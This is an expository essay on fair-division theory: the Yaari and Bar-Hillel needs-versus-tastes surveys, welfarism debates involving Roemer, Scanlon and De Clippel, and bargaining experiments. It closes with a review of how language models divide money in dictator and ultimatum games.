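Support for the egalitarian division fell from 82 percent to 6 percent when the story changed from needs to tastes, and support for the Nash division rose from 3 percent to 47 percent. Each bargaining solution has the same inputs in both versions, so no solution can match the most popular answer in both.

The choices do not show which rule people had in mind. Someone who gave Jones 12 grapefruit may have wanted to maximise total enjoyment, or may have noticed that this gives each man 12 pieces of the fruit that suits him. Neither reason involves multiplying gains. The form may also have affected the size of the gap. Yaari and Bar-Hillel describe listing vitamin totals beside the options but mention no dollar totals for the taste problems, so equality may have been easier to notice in the vitamin problems.

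### When Smith absorbs more or less

The 50 mg version produced a similar contrast. The table also includes a version about beliefs, in which Jones thinks a grapefruit contains 100 mg of the vitamin and an avocado none, while Smith thinks each contains 50 mg.

| Jones gets | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) | Beliefs (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
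| 6 grapefruit | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 2% | 35% | 7% |

With needs at 50 mg, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give Jones eight grapefruit, so the 82 percent who chose that division could have been following either. The two solutions differ in the 20 mg version. There, 82 percent gave Jones four grapefruit, as the egalitarian solution does, so most people were dividing according to need.

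Support for equal vitamins fell from 82 to 38 percent when Smith's absorption fell further, to only 9.1 milligrams from each piece of fruit. The division that equalises vitamins gives Jones two grapefruit and each man about 200 milligrams. Another 27 percent of the 52 respondents gave Jones six grapefruit, 17 percent split each fruit equally, 12 percent gave Jones all the grapefruit, and 6 percent gave him eight. The drop in support is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 13 percentage points for a sample of 52.

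A likely reason is that Jones loses more for each milligram Smith gains as Smith's absorption falls. When Smith absorbs 50 milligrams per piece, Jones loses two milligrams for every one that Smith gains from a grapefruit. At 20 milligrams Jones loses five, and at 9.1 he loses 11. Maximin and the egalitarian solution give no weight to this loss, however large it gets. Most respondents evidently did, although the fixed list makes it hard to say how they weighed it. Someone who thought Jones should have three or four grapefruit at 9.1 milligrams would have had to write that in.

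The result is less clear in the taste versions. When Smith's price fell from $0.50 to $0.20, the share of people giving Jones all 12 grapefruit rose from 35 to 47 percent, but the share giving him at least eight fell from 87 to 75 percent. The $0.20 version also offered four grapefruit in place of nine. Some people who would have given Jones nine may have given him 12 instead, so the rise to 47 percent is weak evidence that respondents penalised Smith for caring less about fruit.

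### Differences in belief

One could argue that Jones's and Smith's beliefs should not matter, because the fruits contain the same vitamins whoever eats them and so neither man has a greater need. A third of respondents chose equal shares of each fruit, the division this argument supports.

However, both men would prefer to trade. If Jones gave up his six avocados for three of Smith's grapefruit, each would expect to get more vitamins, so holding them to equal shares would require coercion. Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider the reply that a moral person would refuse the trade. Jones thinks avocados provide no vitamins, so he believes the trade would cut Smith's intake from 600 milligrams to 300, while Smith believes it would cut Jones's from 600 to 450. But it isn't clear that Jones has a duty to protect Smith from beliefs that only Jones considers mistaken.

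About half the respondents instead gave each man 800 milligrams by his own count. The two totals rest on contradictory beliefs about the same fruit, so their equality means little. More than half of 44 economists and economics graduate students made the same choice, even though they had several weeks to think about it.

To remove the issue of coercion, Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked 62 people, mostly economists from lecture audiences, about an estate worth $1,000. One heir is certain it is worth $1,200, and the other is certain it is worth $800. They are not on speaking terms, so neither will learn what the other receives. Fifty-two percent gave each heir $500, and 48 percent gave $600 to the heir with the higher estimate and $400 to the other, so that each would think he had received half.

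### Two problems about need

A critic could attribute the gap between needs and tastes to mixing two kinds of utility. Yaari and Bar-Hillel therefore wrote an eighth question in which both men's claims again rest on need. Each grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F, and each avocado 100 milligrams of vitamin G. Jones needs F, but his body must use half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of F. Smith needs only G.

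If Jones gets x grapefruit and y avocados, he absorbs the smaller of 100x and 200y milligrams, and Smith absorbs 100(12 − y). Smith has no use for grapefruit, so they can all go to Jones. The efficient pairs for Jones and Smith are (200y, 1200 − 100y), with y from 0 to 6. As y increases, Jones gains two milligrams for every one Smith loses. The pairs form a line from (0, 1200) to (1200, 600), the same line as in the 50 mg version.

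| Milligrams (Jones, Smith) | Avocados for Jones in question 8 | 50 mg version (163 people) | Question 8 (110 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (600, 600) | 6, with 6 grapefruit | 8% | 2% |
| (600, 900) | 3 | 0% | 23% |
| (800, 800) | 4 | 82% | 37% |
| (900, 750) | 4½ | 8% | not offered |
| (1200, 600) | 6 | 2% | 38% |

Support for equal totals fell from 82 to 37 percent, although the men could reach the same pairs in both problems. Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledge that they left out the option corresponding to (900, 750) by mistake. This can hardly explain the fall, because adding the option would probably have drawn people away from the other answers, including (800, 800). If everyone who chose it in the 50 mg version had picked (800, 800) instead, support would have fallen from 90 to 37 percent.

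They also report that the answers listed for one question in their wider study were so unsuitable that most respondents wrote in their own. They don't say which question it was, but it is unlikely to be question 8, because the four answers listed there account for all the responses.

A more serious difficulty is that the totals in question 8 measure different vitamins. In the 50 mg version both men need vitamin F, so 800 milligrams each is equal in one respect. In question 8, it is much less clear that 800 milligrams of F does Jones as much good as 800 of G does Smith. People who doubted the comparison may have divided the avocados evenly, which gives (1200, 600), because those are the only fruit both men can use. In the 50 mg version people could also choose to divide the contested fruit, the grapefruit, evenly, and nobody did.

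This difficulty helps defenders of the egalitarian solution and maximin, who can say that the same numbers represent different amounts of wellbeing in the two problems. It does not help defenders of the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because those rules are scale invariant and so must treat the problems alike whatever a milligram of G is worth.

### Can better utilities save welfarism?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel take their results as evidence that rules based only on utilities are inadequate. A welfarist can answer that the utilities were wrong. What someone will pay for fruit differs from the good it does them, so needs and tastes should produce different utilities.

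As in question 8, changing the unit makes no difference to the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Changing the shape of the utility function does not help much either. Suppose that in the 20 mg version both men start from nothing and have the same utility function, which rises smoothly with the amount of vitamin they get. At the division most respondents chose, each has 400 milligrams. Moving a small piece of grapefruit from Smith to Jones gives Jones five times as many milligrams as Smith loses. Because they had equal amounts before the move, Jones's utility rises by about five times the percentage that Smith's falls. The product of their utilities therefore increases, so the Nash solution gives Jones more than four grapefruit.

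The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives Jones more than four. His maximum is 1200 milligrams and Smith's is 480, so 400 milligrams is a smaller fraction of Jones's maximum than of Smith's. The result holds however utility rises with the vitamin.

The egalitarian solution can match both answers if someone adjusts the unit by hand, so that each dollar Smith is willing to pay counts as five of Jones's in the taste version. Nothing in the story suggests that Smith gets great enjoyment from fruit he would pay little for, which could justify the adjustment.

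Welfarists have a better defence if they consider how well each man's life is going overall. Someone who likes fruit less than Jones does may still be just as happy, so an impartial divider has little reason to compensate him and can give the grapefruit to the person who will enjoy it most. A shortage of vitamins could make Smith's whole life worse, so a single rule that gives priority to people who are worse off overall might favour Smith in the vitamin problem and Jones in the taste problem. The survey does not refute this kind of welfarism, because it includes no information about how well the men's lives are going.

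But this defence requires much more information than a bargaining problem contains, and someone must first decide which shortages damage a life. Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider the simpler proposal of labelling each problem as one of needs or tastes. They object that most real claims mix the two, and borrow Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires expensive materials. The label also describes the reason for a claim, so a rule that uses it is no longer purely welfarist.

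"Need" may be too broad a label. The Experimental Philosophy Blog summarises recent studies in which impartial observers and decision-makers gave the most weight to survival needs, followed by the needs for a decent life, belonging and autonomy.

### Roemer's mismarriage and Scanlon's reply

John Roemer made a theoretical case against this use of bargaining theory in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). He worked with "economic environments", which specify how much there is of each good and how much utility people get from it, but not what the goods are. He proved that any rule satisfying a set of axioms meant to express equality of resources must equalise welfare instead. He concluded that a theory of justice must take into account the "names" of the goods, because bread and opera tickets may call for different treatment even if they yield the same utilities.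 He did not conclude that justice requires equal welfare.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts that conclusion and Roemer's criticism of bargaining theory. But in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, Scanlon (1986) denies that the theorem shows that equality of resources is incoherent. He argues that Roemer's axioms already include ideas that only a welfarist would accept.

One axiom requires that nobody's utility fall when the total stock of goods grows. An egalitarian about resources would instead require that nobody's bundle of goods get smaller. Roemer cannot express that condition, because you have to know what is in two bundles to compare their sizes.

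Scanlon mainly criticizes an axiom called CONRAD, short for "consistency of resource allocation across dimensions". Roemer motivates it with a story about Andrea and Bob, who get different amounts of utility from corn because their bodies contain different amounts of endorphins. Someone who cares only about resources might ignore Bob's lower utility until they learn that it comes from a shortage of endorphins, which look like a hidden resource. They would then have a reason to count endorphins along with corn.

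CONRAD goes well beyond this story. Suppose some goods have already been allocated, and dividing the remaining goods has the same effects on utility as dividing the goods in another, smaller problem. CONRAD requires the remaining goods to be divided in the same way as the goods in the smaller problem, even if the two sets of goods are different and no hidden resource is involved. Scanlon says the most natural reason to accept this is that utility sums up everything relevant to justice, which is welfarism itself.

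His objection is persuasive, because an egalitarian can agree to count Bob's endorphins without agreeing to divide medicine the same way as opera tickets whenever the utility figures match. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, likewise finds that CONRAD, from Roemer's later reconstruction of bargaining theory, is equivalent to welfarism and probably harder to interpret.

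If utility is not the measure, an egalitarian needs some other way to decide which goods matter. Scanlon proposes interests, such as food, shelter and education, that people share despite their different preferences. Religious freedom can also be one of these interests. A just society should give people fair opportunities to practise their religion, but it need not compensate someone whose religion makes them feel guilty. Believers regard their convictions as right, so it would be odd to treat them as bad luck.

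Scanlon's proposal fits the contrast between needs and tastes. Health is an interest that nearly everyone shares, so Smith's poor absorption gives him a claim that a mild liking for fruit does not. But the proposal doesn't determine how much Jones should give up when Smith absorbs only 9.1 milligrams per piece, and people can still disagree about which interests belong on the list, as Scanlon accepts. He holds that arguments about justice involve names "all the way down", so anyone who wants to change the list must identify a specific interest that it leaves out.

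### Welfarism in Nash's proof

Nash's theorem also depends heavily on welfarism. In *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory*, Roemer (1990) restated the four axioms for rules that start from the available alternatives and people's utility functions instead of from pairs of utilities. In this form, the axioms barely restrict the division. If we choose an efficient outcome in each of any finite number of problems, some rule makes all of those choices and satisfies all four axioms, provided that the choices do not directly contradict an axiom. Such a rule could choose equal totals in the 50 mg version and (1200, 600) in question 8, as many respondents did.

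De Clippel uses an example to show what Nash's framework assumes. In one problem, two people who value money linearly can share up to $4, or get nothing if they disagree. In another, one person can receive up to $16 and the other up to $4. With suitable units of utility, the two problems have the same feasible set, so the Nash solution picks the same pair of utilities in both. This means $2 each in the first problem and a coin toss between $16 for one person and $4 for the other in the second. De Clippel does not call this unreasonable, but he sees no straightforward argument for requiring it from the start.

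He then shows that Nash's result does not depend on assuming welfarism. It follows from the restated axioms and one that is weaker than welfarism, under which the agreement stays the same when people's preferences change only over outcomes they cannot reach. Adding this axiom recovers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only if the parties may bargain over several goods.

This is an improvement for predicting agreements, since bargainers have little reason to care about unreachable outcomes. It is less useful as a standard of justice because De Clippel's problems still consist of outcomes and preferences, so a need can affect the division only by changing what a person prefers.

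### Respondents in other places

The original survey asked mainly young Israelis about hypothetical choices, although Yaari and Bar-Hillel got almost identical answers to the 50 mg problem from economists in Israel and the United States. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* describes further surveys about dividing one or two kinds of fruit between Jones and Smith, who differed only in their needs, beliefs or tastes.

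Studies in other countries suggest that the percentages may not be universal. *A comparative study of equity judgements in Lithuania and Norway* (Jungeilges and Theisen, 2008) found that Norwegians were much more likely than Lithuanians to follow Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off. Gaertner and Jungeilges found a similarly large difference between Western students and students from the Baltic states. The Western students usually gave priority to the needy, but for many this depended on how many other people were involved. This resembles the fall in support for equal vitamins at 9.1 mg, except that only one man lost out in that case.

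The story appears to influence judgements more generally. Jungeilges and Theisen found that judgements depended strongly on context. In *How Context Matters*, Faravelli surveyed economics and sociology students about a choice between equality and efficiency. The economics students were less likely than the sociology students to favour equality when the problem gave little context, but the difference disappeared when the same problem had a meaningful setting.

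### What bargainers equalise

People bargaining for themselves may behave differently from people judging what is just. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) paid 210 volunteers in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, to bargain over virtual hens. In each round, two participants had five minutes to divide 150 hens by exchanging messages and offers. The hens laid eggs, which participants sold for real money. The 12 situations differed in how many eggs each participant's hens laid, how heavily large harvests were taxed, and how many hens each person would get without an agreement.

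Eggs per hen correspond roughly to milligrams per fruit. A scale-invariant solution would not change the division of hens just because one person's hens all became less productive. The participants could see each other's earnings, however, and the most common agreement gave both the same amount of money. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted the agreements poorly.

In five situations, equal earnings left one participant with less than their fallback, the amount they would have had without an agreement. Some pairs still agreed to equal earnings when that participant lost up to 44 percent of their fallback, but pairs rarely did so when the loss was 62 percent or more. On average, the agreements were closest to the deal-me-out solution, which divides the money equally unless someone could get more by walking away, and then gives that person just enough to stay. When Anna can get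 $40 elsewhere, deal-me-out gives her and Ben $50 each, while the three bargaining solutions give her $70 and him $30. If she could get $60 elsewhere, deal-me-out would give her $60 and him $40.

In *On welfarism and scale invariance*, Navarro and Veszteg (2025) tested welfarism and scale invariance separately, assuming that participants cared only about their own earnings. Changing only the end points of a participant's utility scale generally did not affect agreements, which they count as support for welfarism. Changing the unit of the scale did affect agreements, contrary to scale invariance.

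This finding is compatible with the fruit survey, because "welfarism" means something narrower here. The experiment varied the bargaining problem and what the parties knew about each other, but did not compare money that met a need with money that satisfied a taste. Navarro and Veszteg's *On scale invariance*, an earlier conference abstract on the same question, describes the result about end points as partial support for scale invariance.

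Both assumptions held when participants knew only their own figures. A person who wants equal earnings cannot aim for them without knowing what the other person would earn, so bargainers can look indifferent to interpersonal comparisons because they lack the information to make them.

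## Language models in dictator and ultimatum games

Navarro and Veszteg varied how many eggs each person's hens laid, which let them distinguish equal earnings from the Nash solution. Most researchers who study how language models divide money have used two simpler games, the dictator game and the ultimatum game. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Researchers give it the rules of the game as text and treat its written reply as its choice.

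In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about their own payoff gives nothing.

The ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982, gives the second player a veto. The proposer offers the responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. A selfish proposer who expects this will offer the smallest positive amount, which is $1 out of $100 if offers must be in whole dollars.

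People usually share more than this. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of many experiments in which human dictators gave away 28 percent on average. For the ultimatum game, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a mean offer of 40 percent across 37 studies. Ultimatum offers may be higher partly because proposers fear refusal, since human responders often turn down low offers.

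### Why an even split identifies so little

Suppose a model offers $50 out of $100 in the ultimatum game. Both players get nothing if the responder refuses. If they value money linearly, all three bargaining solutions therefore give them $50 each. Maximin and equal shares do the same, and so does division by need or effort if the players are equally needy and did equal work. So the offer isn't evidence for any of these rules over the others.

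The selfish prediction uses the same feasible set and disagreement point as the three standard solutions, but it gives the proposer nearly everything. The difference arises because the selfish prediction depends on the order of moves, which the standard solutions ignore. The proposer makes one offer that the responder cannot counter, so in the weighted Nash solution the proposer would have almost all the bargaining power.

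Giving in the dictator game isn't bargaining, because nobody has to agree to anything. If we modelled it as a bargaining problem, the disagreement point would be (100, 0), since the dictator can keep the whole $100 without a deal, and every solution would leave the recipient with nothing. A dictator who gives $50 may be acting as if both players had to agree to the split. That treats the recipient as having an equal claim to the money, which is a moral judgement, like the choice of a starting point for dividing the fruit.

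Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, describe a similar problem with the instructions researchers give models. A model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might match human offers in a $20 dictator game perfectly, and so might a model told to be self-interested but fair. Only the second instruction still makes sense when the pot is $5, so changing the pot shows which instruction describes people better.

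### Changes that would separate the rules

An experimenter can distinguish between the bargaining solutions by making the same object worth different amounts to the two players. Suppose A and B divide 100 chips, and neither gets anything without an agreement. A can exchange each chip for $3, and B can exchange each for $1. If A gets c chips, A earns 3c dollars and B earns 100 − c dollars.

If A gets c of the 100 chips, A earns 3c dollars and B earns 100 − c dollars. The Nash product, 3c(100 − c), is largest when c is 50. The most A could earn is $300 and the most B could earn is $100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires 3c/300 = (100 − c)/100, which also gives 50. A then earns $150 and B earns $50. The egalitarian solution requires 3c = 100 − c, so A gets 25 chips and each player earns $75. Maximising total earnings gives A all 100 chips.

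A player who gives A 50 chips may be dividing the chips equally rather than following a bargaining solution. An outside option would help to distinguish the two. If A would get $60 without an agreement, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give A 60 chips, and the egalitarian solution gives A 40. A player who divides the chips equally would still give A 50, and one who equalises final earnings would still give A 25.

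One more change makes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ. If neither player has an outside option and A can exchange at most 60 chips, the Nash solution still gives A 50 chips. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A only 37.5, because the cap lowers A's highest possible earnings from $300 to $180.

Other changes also make bargaining and the moral accounts lead to different divisions, even when the players divide ordinary dollars. The table shows A's share of $100 when both players value money linearly and differ only in the way described.

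| Difference between the players | All three bargaining solutions | Equal shares | Proportion to need | Proportion to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A gets $40 without an agreement, B nothing | $70 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A needs $60, B needs $40 | $50 | $50 | $60 | $50 |
| A did 80 percent of the work that earned the money | $50 | $50 | $50 | $80 |

Dictator games remain hard to interpret even with such changes because, as Konow found, people with a stake in the money tend to favour themselves. Preuss and colleagues discuss a human experiment in which the cost of giving varied. They estimate that 78 percent of the law students put their own income ahead of the other person's, so the students' apparent taste for efficiency was partly selfishness. With the chips, if A is the dictator and keeps everything, A might want to raise total earnings or might just be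 greedy. If B is the dictator, a greedy player keeps the chips and one who cares about total earnings gives them all away. Using allocators with no stake in the money avoids this difficulty.

### Models as dictators

Early experiments used models that are now out of date. Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker reported in 2023 that ChatGPT 3.5 tended towards fair divisions. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Benjamin Manning found in a 2024 paper that GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4 could reproduce some results from human experiments.

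Einwiller and colleagues tested eight later models: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The standard task was to divide $10 with another participant. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction and ran each one ten times, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each condition. Each model answered in free text and then converted its own answer into numbers, so the figures depend on the accuracy of that conversion.

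In the dictator game, most of the models typically gave half. The recipient couldn't reject the split, so the risk of rejection can't explain this. When models departed from an even split, they mostly gave more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, but Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others did.

None of the rules in the table recommends giving away more than half when the players are alike. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the models' generosity, including their training, a lack of self-interest, and a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer. If the reason is a lack of self-interest, the usual assumption that money is worth the same to both players no longer holds. A program that cannot spend the money loses nothing by giving it away, so even a rule that only maximises total benefit would give everything to the other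 player.

The wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, sometimes mattered a great deal. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect, except on Mixtral. A long prompt written for DeepSeek made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models more generous, and one written for Grok did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. One written for Claude had no significant effect on any model.

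Gemini also gave away a larger share of larger amounts, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. It was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". These are two names for the same currency, so no account of fairness justifies treating them differently. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split across almost all amounts and units.

Those units included litres of water and kilograms of rice, but neither player was described as thirsty or hungry, so a model had no need-based reason to favour one of them.

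### Offers in the ultimatum game

In the largest recent comparison, Affonso ran 25 newer models from seven developers through 38 games without a system prompt, including an ultimatum game with 100 tokens. Anthropic's Claude models offered 40 to 50 percent, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

The models also played a game like the one in Skyrms's model, in which two players demand shares of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands total more than 100. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 tokens. Demands this low leave more for the other player, but if both players made them, 18 to 36 tokens would go unclaimed. Nothing would be wasted if both demanded 50. A cautious player may still have good reason to demand less, since demanding 50 yields nothing against an opponent who demands 60.

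The generosity in the ultimatum game may also have been caution, though it is unclear to what extent. Most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and the ultimatum game isn't listed among the exceptions. The models could see earlier rounds, so a high offer may have been an attempt to keep the responder from refusing later offers. The nine most capable models also played each fixed opponent only once per game, so their average offers probably rest on few trials. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale.

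The explanations don't show which principle of fair division the models follow either. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 0.2 times for the small model GPT-5 Nano, but someone defending equal shares, need or desert could use the word just as often.

The newest models Affonso tested include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released newer models, and the results may not carry over to them. In games where players choose whether to cooperate, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Models that cooperated more did not demand less, so a model's cooperation rate is a poor guide to how it divides money.

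### Measuring aversion to inequality

Some researchers try to go beyond average offers by estimating how much a player dislikes unequal outcomes. The usual formula comes from a 1999 paper by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If player i gets xᵢ and player j gets xⱼ, then player i's utility is

- xᵢ − α(xⱼ − xᵢ) when i gets less than j, and
- xᵢ − β(xᵢ − xⱼ) when i gets at least as much as j.

The number α measures how much player i dislikes being behind, and β measures how much i dislikes being ahead. If both are zero, the player cares only about money.

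In the ultimatum game, α determines which offers a responder refuses. An offer of s dollars out of $100, with s below 50, leaves the responder 100 − 2s dollars behind the proposer. The responder accepts if s − α(100 − 2s) is at least zero, or when s is at least 100α/(1 + 2α). When α is 1, the responder refuses anything below about $33.

A dictator's gift depends on β. Giving away a dollar costs $1 but narrows the gap by $2, so it is worth doing when 2β is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts that a dictator gives exactly half if β is above one half and nothing if β is below one half. An average human gift of 28 percent can still fit the formula if β varies from person to person.

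Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated α (aversion to being behind) and β (aversion to being ahead) for Gemma-7B, a small Google model. The model played the ultimatum game with pots of 2 to 10 units and could offer only whole units, and the researchers ran each configuration 100 times. They estimated α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542, compared with typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.3. They conclude that the model's choices show more aversion to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

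The estimate of α doesn't fit the choices well. The researchers report that Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, but a responder with an α of 0.454 would refuse both 1 and 2 units out of 10. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 requires 1 − 8α to be at least zero, so α could be no more than 0.125. The small pots may have raised the estimate because responses to them give little information about α. Accepting 1 unit out of 3 shows only that α is no more than 1, and accepting 1 out of 2 shows nothing about α because the split is equal.

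The estimate of β, which is meant to measure dislike of being ahead, comes from offers to a responder who can refuse. A generous offer could therefore reflect either that dislike or an attempt to avoid refusal. A dictator game would rule out the second explanation because the recipient cannot refuse.

In versions that gave the players male or female names, Gemma's average offers were between 46 and 48 percent of the pot. Rounding could explain why these averages are below half, so they don't necessarily show that Gemma favored itself. A proposer who always offered half, rounded down to a whole unit, would average about 46 percent over pots of 2 to 10.

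The formula makes a more specific prediction for the chips. Suppose a dictator with a β of 0.542 is in A's position, where each chip is worth $3. Giving one to B costs A $3 and narrows the gap by $4. Narrowing the gap is worth 0.542 times $4, or about $2.20, to A, which is less than the $3 lost, so A keeps everything. In B's position, the same dictator loses only $1 per chip and the gap still narrows by $4, so B gives chips away until both players earn $75. This is the egalitarian division, but the dictator reaches it by comparing final earnings and would ignore an outside option, which the egalitarian solution takes into account.

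Even for people, a good fit to such a formula is weak evidence about motives. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares 526 candidate formulas for social preferences, and none of the major standard ones based on outcomes ranks near the top. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) gives another explanation for why people refuse offers, in which players also consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. A player who gives this enough weight never offers less than they would accept. Gemma's high offers and low acceptance threshold are compatible with that description too.

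### Reasoning and mood

Some newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares one such model, OpenAI's o1, with GPT-4o, which does not do this. o1 gave less in the dictator game. It also punished less in the ultimatum game, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.083). The evidence that o1 punishes less was stronger in two other games about punishing unfair behaviour.

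Comparing o1 with GPT-4o does not establish that reasoning makes models selfish, since the two may differ in other ways. Affonso found almost the same cooperation rate in Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning (39.3 percent) as without it (39.8 percent). DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek V3. These results come from cooperation games, so they do not show what the models would do as dictators.

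In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models satisfy the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to define utility. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied these axioms more consistently. The researchers argue that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements of rational choice, which makes it doubtful that they have stable utilities to estimate. This criticism applies to most of the models in the dictator experiments.

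The same researchers induced emotions in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, either through the prompt or by directly altering its internal activity, and tested whether this changed how it divides money. Sadness and disgust made it refuse unfair offers more often, and sadness made it give more as a dictator. Human experiments have found similar effects. But a dictator's mood changes neither the pot nor the recipient, so a model that gives more when sadness is induced is responding to something other than need, desert or bargaining position.

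### What people expect of a model that plays for them

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied how people judge a language model that divides money on someone's behalf. The study used representative samples of 1,153 people in the UK and 1,505 in the US. Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible choice was. They could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report what they thought others believed.

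The British participants judged dictators who divided £10. Some were told that a person had made the choice, and others were told that the person had left it to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But the same division usually got a lower rating when a model had made it, and the difference was statistically significant for every gift from £0 to £7. The difference was largest for a gift of £4, at about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, and was about 0.20 for the equal split. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when a model had made the choice.

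The American participants rated a refusal in the ultimatum game about the same whether a person or a model had refused, so there was little sign that people object to a model enforcing fairness for its user. They found it more appropriate to refuse an offer if a model had made it, but the difference was clear only for generous offers of at least 60% of the money.

These results give developers a reason to make equal division the default in the simplest case, but they do not show why people consider it fair, because the dictator and the recipient had no stated differences in need or work.

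### Recall of famous games

A model may offer half because its training text covered these games. Both are decades old, and the text probably included many descriptions of them and their results. Researchers often make the games easy to recognise. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the responder's prompt describes the ultimatum game by name as part of an economic experiment.

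Recall is difficult to rule out from the standard game alone, because a model could have learned either of two responses from its training text. According to textbooks, a selfish responder accepts any positive offer, but people in experiments often refuse low ones. Gemma makes an offer typical of people but follows the textbook rule for accepting.

The evidence on recall is mixed. Gemini treated "BTC" and "Bitcoin" differently, which suggests that associations in text affect its choices but doesn't show that it recalled the dictator game. In the same experiment, Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to half even when the amounts had 10 or 20 decimal places. Those exact problems are unlikely to be in their training data, but a model could still recall that half is the usual answer and apply it to any number.

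Inventing new games can reduce the problem. Manning and Horton created 883,320 variations on a game about strategic reasoning, almost none of which can have been in the training text. They collected choices from 4,500 people in a random sample of 1,500 of these games. When GPT-4o's instructions drew on a theory of how people reason, it gave on average 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people actually made as it did without those instructions. The games mostly test how people anticipate each other's choices, though, so they provide little evidence of how a model would answer if asked how money should be divided.

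*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a more direct test. It uses four versions of the ultimatum game:

- the standard game;
- a version with the same payoffs but a different story and different names for the actions;
- a version that also changes the numbers;
- a version in which the responder gets 40 points for refusing.

In the last version, a responder who wants as many points as possible should refuse any offer below 40. The researchers test nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games for each. A model that refuses a low offer such as 10 may just be repeating human behaviour, because people often refuse such offers in the standard game. Offers of 33 and 37 are more informative because people usually accept them in the standard game, and the textbook rule is also to accept them, but here the responder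 would earn more by refusing.

### Which features the experiments changed

In this last version, equal shares and the bargaining solutions also give different splits. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal and the pot is 100 points, the responder is in the same position as Anna with her $40 offer, so all three solutions give the responder 70 points and the proposer 30. Equal shares give each of them 50, and so does the deal-me-out solution that Navarro and Veszteg found closest to human agreements. A selfish proposer who expects a selfish responder offers 41. Proposers' offers could therefore distinguish between several of these rules. The fixed offers to responders stop at 50, so they can't show whether a responder would hold out for 70.

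The other experiments with models are less useful because none of their changes gives one player a greater need or a larger part in earning the money. Einwiller and colleagues varied the instructions, amounts and units, Corazzini and colleagues varied the size of the pot and the players' gender, and Affonso varied the model and the opponent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) asks responders for the smallest offer they would accept, which reveals more than a single decision to accept or refuse would, but it uses the standard payoffs.

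Some experiments cannot show whether a model follows a utilitarian, Nash or maximin rule, whatever the model chooses. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), players read each other's strategies, and a dictator can only share the money equally or take all of it. Because each additional unit of money adds less to a player's utility, sharing equally gives the highest total utility, the highest product of utilities and the best result for the worse-off player. Utilitarian, Nash and maximin players would therefore all share equally.

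Manning and Horton's study is closer to the chip example because it also varies the possible payoffs in dictator choices. They tell GPT-4o how much weight to give self-interest, efficiency and inequality, and adjust those weights to match human choices. This tests whether the model can imitate people with particular preferences, not how it would divide the money without such instructions.

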